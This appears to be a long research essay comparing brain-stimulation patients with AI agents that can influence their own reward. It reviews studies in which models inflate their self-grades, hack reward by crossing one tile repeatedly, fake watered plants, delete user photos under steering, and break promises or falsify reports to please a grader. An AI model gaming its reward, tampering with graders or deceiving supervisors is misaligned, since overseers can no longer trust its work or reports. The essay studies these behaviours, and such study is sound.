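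The batteries in patients' stimulators also run down. *Integrating precision medicine in the study and clinical treatment* describes a man with OCD who forgot his charger on a four-day trip. Over about 24 hours his symptoms returned in full, including suicidal feelings, and he has taken the charger on long trips ever since. He is guarding his supply of stimulation for the sake of a life that now includes a wife and volunteer work at his church, so his case looks more like goal preservation than redirection. In *A randomised, double-blind, sham-controlled trial of deep brain stimulation*, every participant except one who withdrew needed a new stimulator because the battery had run down. One asked for the replacement even though the treatment hadn't worked, hoping that it still might.

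Other patients stay well without stimulation, so they have no reason to protect it. *Sustained Recovery in a Treatment-Refractory Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder Patient* describes a man whose OCD score fell from 22 to 3. At a routine check nine months after the operation, his psychiatrist found that the stimulator's battery had been flat for a long time. The man was still well and apparently hadn't felt the lack of stimulation.

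Doctors can also intervene. Levin-Carrion and colleagues list three reports on DBS for addiction in which clinicians changed the settings after a patient became hypomanic. We don't know what those patients would have done if the high had continued. An artificial agent without doctors or tolerance is more likely than a patient to become idle or to spend its time guarding its supply of reward. But the body's limits can also make a patient more idle, as physical weakness may have done for the woman with the dial.

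### Goals formed before the access

Most electrode patients were adults who had formed attachments over decades before their surgery. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, which he calls "deliberate incomplete exploration". Doing this requires goals worth protecting and enough self-knowledge to see the danger. An agent trained from scratch that stumbles on its reward switch early in training has neither, so goal preservation is much less likely for it than the patients' cases suggest.

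Language models are in between. As Pope points out, a brain receives reward throughout life, while a language model usually learns to predict text first and gets reward training afterwards. By then it has been trained on a great deal of text about what people care about. It is uncertain whether this gives the model goals to defend, and the text training may matter less the longer the reward training runs.

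A capable agent that gains access to its own reward late might protect its goals even more firmly than a person would. Byrnes imagines someone working on a long disarmament project who turns down a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. Any agent with plans for the distant future has the same reason to refuse. But people also welcome some changes in what they want and call them growing wiser. Byrnes takes this as proof that intelligent agents don't always resist such changes, though he allows for the cynical view that people approve of them because they have no choice.

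### Learning that continues and learning that stops

Byrnes describes the brain as running two learning processes at once. One updates beliefs, as when someone learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the other updates desires, as when someone tries a new activity and likes it. Both continue for life, so a patient's brain keeps learning from the reward signal when an electrode or drug alters it.

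Developers can switch the second process off by setting the learning rate α to zero. With α at 0.1, raising the lever's reward from 1 to 10 lifts its value from 1 to 1.9 after one press, but with α at zero the value stays at 1 however large the reward. A deployed model with fixed weights is roughly in this position. It could overwrite its reward without becoming more likely to do so again, so it could not go through the slow change seen in Parkinson's patients. Fixed weights therefore favour goal preservation, but this means little because nothing has tested the goals.

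This protection is weaker if the model can see its past rewards, because it can then change its behaviour without any change to its weights, as Gwern's network with a memory did. Developers may also train the next version on records that include the altered reward, which would delay the change in behaviour until that version. If the agent never stops learning, as Byrnes expects of brain-like AI, its desires will match the reward function more and more closely, including the function's errors, and wireheading will become more likely.

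The brain may have its own way of switching this learning off in some situations. Byrnes suggests that compassion is shaped by time spent with other people, and that the brain doesn't revise it when nobody is there. This would explain why most people don't gradually learn to cheat their absent friends, even when cheating would benefit them.

### Many drives and one number

Treatments that act on reward often affect only part of what motivates a person. According to Scanferla and Djamshidian, models suggest that stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus mainly makes patients respond faster, while dopamine drugs mainly alter how they choose between rewards and risks. Pleasure may be separate from both. In *The Pursuit of Value*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues that it is empirically implausible that pleasant experience and the brain's reward signals are the same thing.

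People also get rewards just from thinking, whereas nearly all artificial reward functions depend only on what the agent does or what happens in the world. Byrnes gives the example of someone who realises that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment. For the same reason, a patient can feel guilty about her family while she is alone with her button.

Suppose a woman's total reward is the sum of contributions from several brain systems. Visiting her daughter adds 2 for the company, and staying away subtracts 3 for guilt. If electrical stimulation adds a constant 10, her totals are 12 and 7, so visiting is still better by 5. An artificial agent that overwrites its total reward with 10 gets 10 either way, so it no longer has a reason to prefer the visit.

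Training an artificial agent usually relies on a single total reward. Many researchers accept the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out to specify the conditions that goals must meet for this to be true. Even when goals meet those conditions, combining them in one number means that a single change can corrupt them all. Such an agent is therefore more likely than a patient to collapse into idleness.

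### Reward as a target and reward as evidence

The comparison so far assumes that reward plays the same role in a person as in a standard learning algorithm. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, doubts this. In the standard theory, reward both updates the agent's estimates and is what the agent tries to get. In people, he argues, it is hard to find anything that does both. If reward is the brain's innate response to food, sex and injury, then science and love are only ways of triggering that response, and the best life is spent pressing a button that triggers it. If reward is instead the achievement of goals that people acquire, such as their children's happiness, we still need to explain how they learned those goals without already having something to aim for.

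His solution is to separate the two jobs. The mind aims at a hidden quantity that he calls basic value, and reward signals are evidence about it, much as signals from the retina are evidence about distance. In a simple version, which he gives in an exchange with Byrnes,

r = θ + ε

Here θ (theta) is the basic value, r is the reward signal, and ε (epsilon) is random noise. An agent that receives an r of 10 should normally raise its estimate of θ. But if it knows that it produced the 10 by editing its memory, r carries no information about θ, and the estimate should not change. Such an agent has no reason to wirehead, because it would only be deceiving itself. De Font-Reaulx doesn't claim that basic value exists outside the mind. For example, a man may organise his whole life around holiness even if nothing in the world is holy.

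One limit of this account, which he acknowledges, is that ordinary temporal-difference learning arrives at the right values if the reward signal is correct on average, but not if it is consistently misleading, as when the brain rewards sugar and the person's real goal is healthy eating. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a more general limit. A world in which the observed rewards are correct can look identical to one in which the true rewards are exactly reversed, so no agent can do well in both without some assumption about how the signal goes wrong. An agent that treats reward as evidence therefore has to know where its reward comes from.

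Patients often know where their sensations come from, but knowing doesn't always help. The woman with the dial knew, and her pleas for limits fit the theory, but her urges persisted, just as an optical illusion still looks real to someone who knows it is an illusion. De Font-Reaulx describes what a rational agent would do, and the patients are evidence that people only partly manage to do it.

Byrnes, in the same exchange, was unconvinced that the distinction fits people. He defines a reward function by its role in the algorithm, and says that how the trained agent feels about it depends on the algorithm. That seems right for predicting how any particular machine will behave. But an agent that treated reward as evidence and could recognise its own tampering would be more likely to preserve its goals than a patient, whose brain keeps learning from a reward she knows is artificial.

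### Who gets into the record

The clinical record covers few people, most of them very ill. Illness had often displaced their goals before surgery, so a return to old interests may show relief from symptoms more than resistance to reward. Someone whose life has already fallen apart also loses less by pressing a button all day. An artificial agent that was doing well at its task would have more to lose, by its own standards, which makes collapse somewhat less likely than in these patients.

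Many trials of deep brain stimulation (DBS) go unpublished. In *Research waste of randomized controlled trials related to deep brain stimulation*, Zeng, Fei and colleagues (2026) found 26 registered late-stage trials that had finished by the end of 2024. Seventeen (65%) were unpublished, including six of the seven psychiatric trials, and half of the 26 had 29 participants or fewer. They excluded over 2,000 other records that didn't carry a late-stage label, so the share of trials that go unpublished could be quite different for DBS research as a whole.

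Research on anorexia shows how misleading the published results can be. Müller, Riedmüller and van Oosterhout (2015), in *Rivaling paradigms in psychiatric neurosurgery*, found only 27 published cases of brain surgery for the illness, but learned at conferences that surgeons had treated several times as many people. In the journal papers, 61% of 18 patients who received deep brain stimulation returned to a normal weight, but a book chapter on a separate group reported improvement in only 3 of 15. Sankary, Nallapan and colleagues (2020), in *Publication of Study Exit Procedures in Clinical Trials of Deep Brain Stimulation*, found that researchers also report inconsistently how people join and leave trials. Reports could therefore easily omit a patient who left because his doctor refused him more current, even though such a case would matter a great deal here.

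When trials and disappointing results go unreported, recovery looks more common than it is, and so does goal preservation. Single case reports of self-stimulation have the opposite bias, because dramatic collapses are more likely to be reported. We can't assume these errors cancel out, because the first mostly affects evidence about patients whose doctors set the current, and the second mostly affects evidence about patients who set it themselves.

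| Difference | More likely in an artificial agent than the patients suggest | Less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Exact access to the reward | Collapse if it wants reward; goal preservation if it wants something else | Accidental redirection, if it can foresee the effects |
| No tolerance, fatigue or doctor | Collapse; redirection towards guarding the supply | Goal preservation |
| Access early in training | Collapse or redirection | Goal preservation |
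| Fixed weights | Goal preservation, mostly untested | Gradual redirection |
| A single reward number | Collapse | Goal preservation |
| Reward treated as evidence | Goal preservation | Collapse |
| Patients already very ill | Goal preservation | Collapse |
| Striking cases get published | Goal preservation | Collapse |
| Failed trials go unpublished | Collapse or redirection | Goal preservation |

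## What AI models do when they can influence their own reward

Since 2025 researchers have let AI models set their own rewards, reset their own needs and adjust their own internal activity, so theorists no longer have to rely only on analogies with people. Most of the models tested are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026. None had commitments it could neglect, such as a job or a family, and several had nothing useful to do instead of taking the reward.

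### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting gave language models almost direct control over their own reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to summarise news stories, do single-digit arithmetic and judge whether film reviews were positive. In one condition, the model answered, graded its own answer from 0 to 1, and received that grade as its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. The prompts were identical, so any extra grade inflation in the first condition must come from the model's control over its reward.

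Inflation here means the average grade minus the average accuracy. In summarisation it reached about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it was not, so control over the reward accounts for about 0.37. Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, a quarter of its accuracy when it didn't grade itself. In arithmetic, models hardly inflated their grades when the grades didn't affect their reward. Mistral did inflate its arithmetic grades when they were its reward, but it still got 75% of the sums right. Its inflation was therefore at most 0.25, since a grade can't exceed 1.

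Africa and Ting suspect that models inflate their scores more in summarising than in arithmetic because an ambiguous task makes a guaranteed reward more attractive. Their scoring method may explain part of this gap more simply. They scored summaries by overlap with a reference text, which can give even a good summary a low score. A model that always gives itself full marks will therefore show far more inflation in summarising than in arithmetic.

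They also suggest that a capable model may add correct answers and high grades together as two sources of reward, but when the grade was the reward, a correct answer earned nothing. Mistral more likely kept its existing arithmetic skill because the training gave it no incentive to lose it. It could also do the sum and give itself full marks in the same round, so unlike the agent in the switch example, it never had to give up the task for the reward.

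### Agents with a shortcut

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave a simple agent a shortcut to reward alongside a task that was still worth doing. The agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also has needs to explore, to pick things up and to open things, each of which starts at 0.5 and grows slowly. It gains reward when the sum of their squares falls and loses reward when the sum rises. One extra action resets all the needs to zero, which immediately gives the agent the full starting sum of 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 as reward. Repeating the action only recovers the reward lost as the needs grew back, so the agent can never get more than 0.75 in total from its needs in one attempt.

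Reaching the goal quickly adds nearly 1 to this reward, so the best plan is to press once or twice and also solve the task. Metoyer's agents didn't learn to do this. With the reset action, only 2 of 80 training runs produced an agent that reliably solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, the figures were 0 of 20 with the reset action and 20 of 20 without it.

These agents were choosing among their seven actions almost at random. An observer might mistake them for idle wireheads, but they had failed to learn rather than judged the shortcut to be worth more than the goal. In one set of runs, agents rewarded only for the task solved it 11 times in 20, while those that could also reset their needs solved it once. With a penalty of 0.1 for each press, agents solved the task in every run. With a penalty of 0.01, they solved it in only 3 of 20.

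In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rewrote the AI safety gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017, as text for language models. Some of the puzzles have both a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In the tomato-watering puzzle, a model can use a bucket to make every plant look watered, so the bucket is a miniature delusion box. GPT-5-mini got a visible reward of 13.3, out of a maximum of about 55, and a hidden score of 3.4, so it probably used the bucket some of the time. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both measures. The prompts didn't state the aim or the reward rules, so a model could have used the bucket without understanding its effect.

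Another puzzle contains a flask of whisky that gives a small reward but makes the agent's later moves mostly random. All four models scored close to the maximum, as a current-goal agent would if it foresaw the effect. But these scores don't prove foresight, because a model can score well by misunderstanding a test. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did well on a test of accepting shutdown because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object it could collect.

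Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen models by reinforcement learning on a boat race that rewards crossing arrow tiles. The models learned to move back and forth over a single tile. The two largest ended with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero, while completing laps would have earned about 50. The reward rule worked as written, so this is reward hacking, not wireheading. Çağatan and Zhao didn't train any model on the tomato or whisky puzzles, so we don't know whether training would have made tampering more common.

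### Images and text that models prefer

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues had AI models choose between pairs of experiences, such as helping with good news or helping with fraud, and used each model's choices to score the experiences. They then searched for inputs with the highest possible scores, which they call "euphorics". For text, they used reinforcement learning to produce passages that a model would prefer, one of which describes warm sunlight, fresh bread and good friends.

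To make the images, researchers started from random noise and repeatedly changed every pixel slightly to raise the score. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the study, reports that for one model the image outscored the best natural picture after about 75 of 500 steps. People see only coloured noise in the finished images, but models describe pandas, smiley faces and gardens.

In the test most like self-stimulation, a model chose among four options without being told what they did. One led to euphoric images, one to pleasant natural images, one to unpleasant natural images, and one to images optimised to be disliked. The model had to try each option once and could then choose freely. Over 100 rounds, three models chose the euphoric option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

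Ren and colleagues had optimised the images to win comparisons, so some preference for them is unsurprising. But the models also had to discover which option led to the images and keep choosing it, much as a rat finds the right lever. The test doesn't show whether the models would neglect a task for the images, because they had no other task to do. Similarly, a patient who prefers one of four buttons hasn't shown that she would neglect her family to press it.

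The study offers some evidence of what models would do to get more euphoric stimuli. Researchers made requests that safety training teaches models to refuse, and presented euphoric images as a reward or disliked images as a threat. Models complied most often with the euphoric images and least often with the disliked ones, but the differences were usually under 10 percentage points and mostly under 5. If the threat was a punishment for refusing, it should have raised compliance. The images may have changed how agreeable the models were, rather than giving them a reason to comply. In contrived comparisons, some models also chose a euphoric passage over saving a human life, but these choices were hypothetical and had no consequences.

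The models' scores on five standard tests, including tests of mathematics and programming, did not drop meaningfully after exposure. An image made for one model had little or no effect on others.

These results don't show that a model enjoys anything. The researchers optimised the inputs only for being chosen, but the models' ratings of their own state also rose, from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and their writing became more cheerful. This suggests that the measures share a cause inside the model, but the cause could be that the model recognises the noise as a picture of something nice, such as a baby panda. The Center for AI Safety writes that today's systems are "not necessarily conscious", and uses "functional wellbeing" to mean behaviour that resembles wellbeing, whether or not the model feels anything.

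### Models that can adjust their own activity

Researchers can also steer a language model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity while it runs. Steering is the nearest equivalent to an electrode. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) made a "positive" pattern by comparing a model's activity on passages about states such as contentment and relief with its activity on passages about distress and dread. They reversed this pattern to make a negative one.

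Berg and Kaiser then gave the controls to OLMo-2-32B, an open model. It first wrote two replies under an unexplained "adjustment", which was the steering. Over eight rounds, it could then use one tool to apply the adjustment again and another to clear it. They ran 200 conversations in each condition.

| Adjustment | Cleared it when it was on (share of turns) |
|---|---|
| Negative, full strength | About 35% |
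| Negative, half strength | About 21% |
| Random pattern | About 7% |
| Positive | 4–5% |

At the first opportunity, the model gave itself the full positive adjustment in 13.5% of conversations. It used the tool in 10% of conversations where the earlier replies had not been steered, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The model was therefore much more likely to escape the negative pattern than to seek the positive one.

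The model tried the positive pattern and mostly left it alone. If the pattern works as a strong reward, this would lean towards goal preservation, except that the model had no task to protect and only had to report how things were going. It is also unclear whether the pattern was rewarding. In a related experiment, Berg and Kaiser steered models during descriptions of visits to two meaningless "zones", then asked the models which zone they would continue in. Models favoured the zone linked with positive steering. But in the three models tested, steering during a fictional woman's visits changed their choice about as much as steering during their own. The pattern seems to have marked the zone as good for anybody, rather than given the model a pleasure it wanted again.

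Berg and Kaiser also describe an experiment by Black and Bloom, who gave two Qwen3 models patterns associated with states such as calm and focus. The models didn't ordinarily use these patterns during tasks, but sometimes did after a simulated user had repeatedly rejected their work.

Models sometimes press buttons under a negative pattern for reasons other than escaping it. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) based a test on research in which animals give themselves painkillers. They used steering or further training to put Qwen 2.5 models into a state associated with pain, then offered them buttons. The models chose buttons that would delete the user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51 to 94% of trials, compared with 0 to 5% normally.

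These models also pressed harmful buttons that offered nothing in return, so their choices don't show that they would do anything for relief. When the 32-billion-parameter model had to choose between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, it chose the harmful one 94% of the time. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the pattern mostly disrupted the models' usual avoidance of harm. An equivalent control for a patient would be a button she knew did nothing.

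States that arise without steering have weaker effects. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, note that in the same research, harsh conversations increased pain-related activity but never led a model to choose the harmful option. Milder misconduct was easier to produce. When they repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers, its rate of reading an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. So a model may be more likely to cheat for its reward after repeated failure, even without steering.

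### Beliefs about what the grader rewards

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking, which means choosing behaviour because of what the model believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's output. A model that seeks reward and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers had to put reward and the developers' intentions in conflict.

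Researchers took checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and trained copies of each on invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a programming task.

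| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the late checkpoint, the model's honesty had come to depend much more on its beliefs about the grader. The late checkpoint broke fewer promises than the early one when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, so the model had not simply become more dishonest. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

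Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 programming tests, the models' average shift towards the grader's preference grew during training, although the growth was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Their choices when users, leadership and an invented EU law conflicted changed comparatively little. To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

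These figures measure reward-seeking, not wireheading, because o3 could do what it thought the grader wanted but couldn't access the grader to alter the score directly. A reward-seeking model might tamper with its grader if it could, but this experiment didn't test that. Breaking the promise allowed o3 to finish the programming task, so the result doesn't meet Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, which would take the reward and leave the task undone. The method also can't distinguish between valuing approval for its own sake and valuing it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to the model's goals.

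Byrnes and Gao expect someone who knows about a drug only from reports to be fairly indifferent to it until she tries it. In the experiment, by contrast, the late checkpoint had only read about what the grader rewarded, and it still changed its behaviour. A language model may therefore start to pursue a new reward before it has ever received it.

Højmark and colleagues expect more training to strengthen this tendency, because working out what the grader rewards is useful in almost every training environment. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training episodes in one environment. Training can reinforce both a habit that works only there and a general habit of pleasing the grader 10,000 times. If the developer spreads the episodes evenly over 100 environments, training can reinforce each local habit only 100 times, but it can still reinforce pleasing the grader 10,000 times. More variety should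 therefore favour pleasing the grader over local habits. It would favour an honest wish to help for the same reason, provided that graders consistently rewarded it.

### How close the parallels with patients are

| What the model could influence | Nearest outcome | Parallel with patients |
|---|---|---|
| Its own grade during training | Collapse of the task in Llama; apparent goal preservation in Mistral | Close to self-stimulation |
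| Its needs, through a reset action | Collapse of the task, through failed learning | Partial |
| The appearance of the tomato plants | Unclear | Mostly verbal |
| Which images it saw | Unclear, with no task to give up | Partial |
| A positive internal pattern | Leans towards goal preservation | Close in method, uncertain in effect |
| A negative internal pattern | None of the three | Close to taking a drug to escape distress |
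| Only its response to the grader | None yet; a changed grader could cause redirection | Mostly verbal |

Self-grading is close to self-stimulation because the reward follows the act and training then strengthens the behavior that earned it. The image and steering experiments look more like drugs and electrodes, but as far as anyone has shown, their effects last only while the images or steered replies remain in the conversation, so they can't reproduce a craving that grows over months. OLMo readily removing a negative pattern is similar to Parkinson's patients taking extra levodopa to avoid the low mood between doses, although nobody knows whether the model has a mood to avoid.

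In other cases, people and models have little in common beyond the word used to describe their behaviour. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) found that models took more gambling-like risks when they could choose their own bets or set their own profit goals. The paper uses "addiction-like" only to describe behaviour. A Parkinson's patient may start to gamble after a drug changes how he responds to wins and losses, whereas these models took bigger risks because the rules of the game and the instructions changed. The models that shuffled over one tile in the boat race look like patients with punding, but they collected a reward with each crossing, while many of those patients get nothing from sorting and dismantling things and still can't stop.
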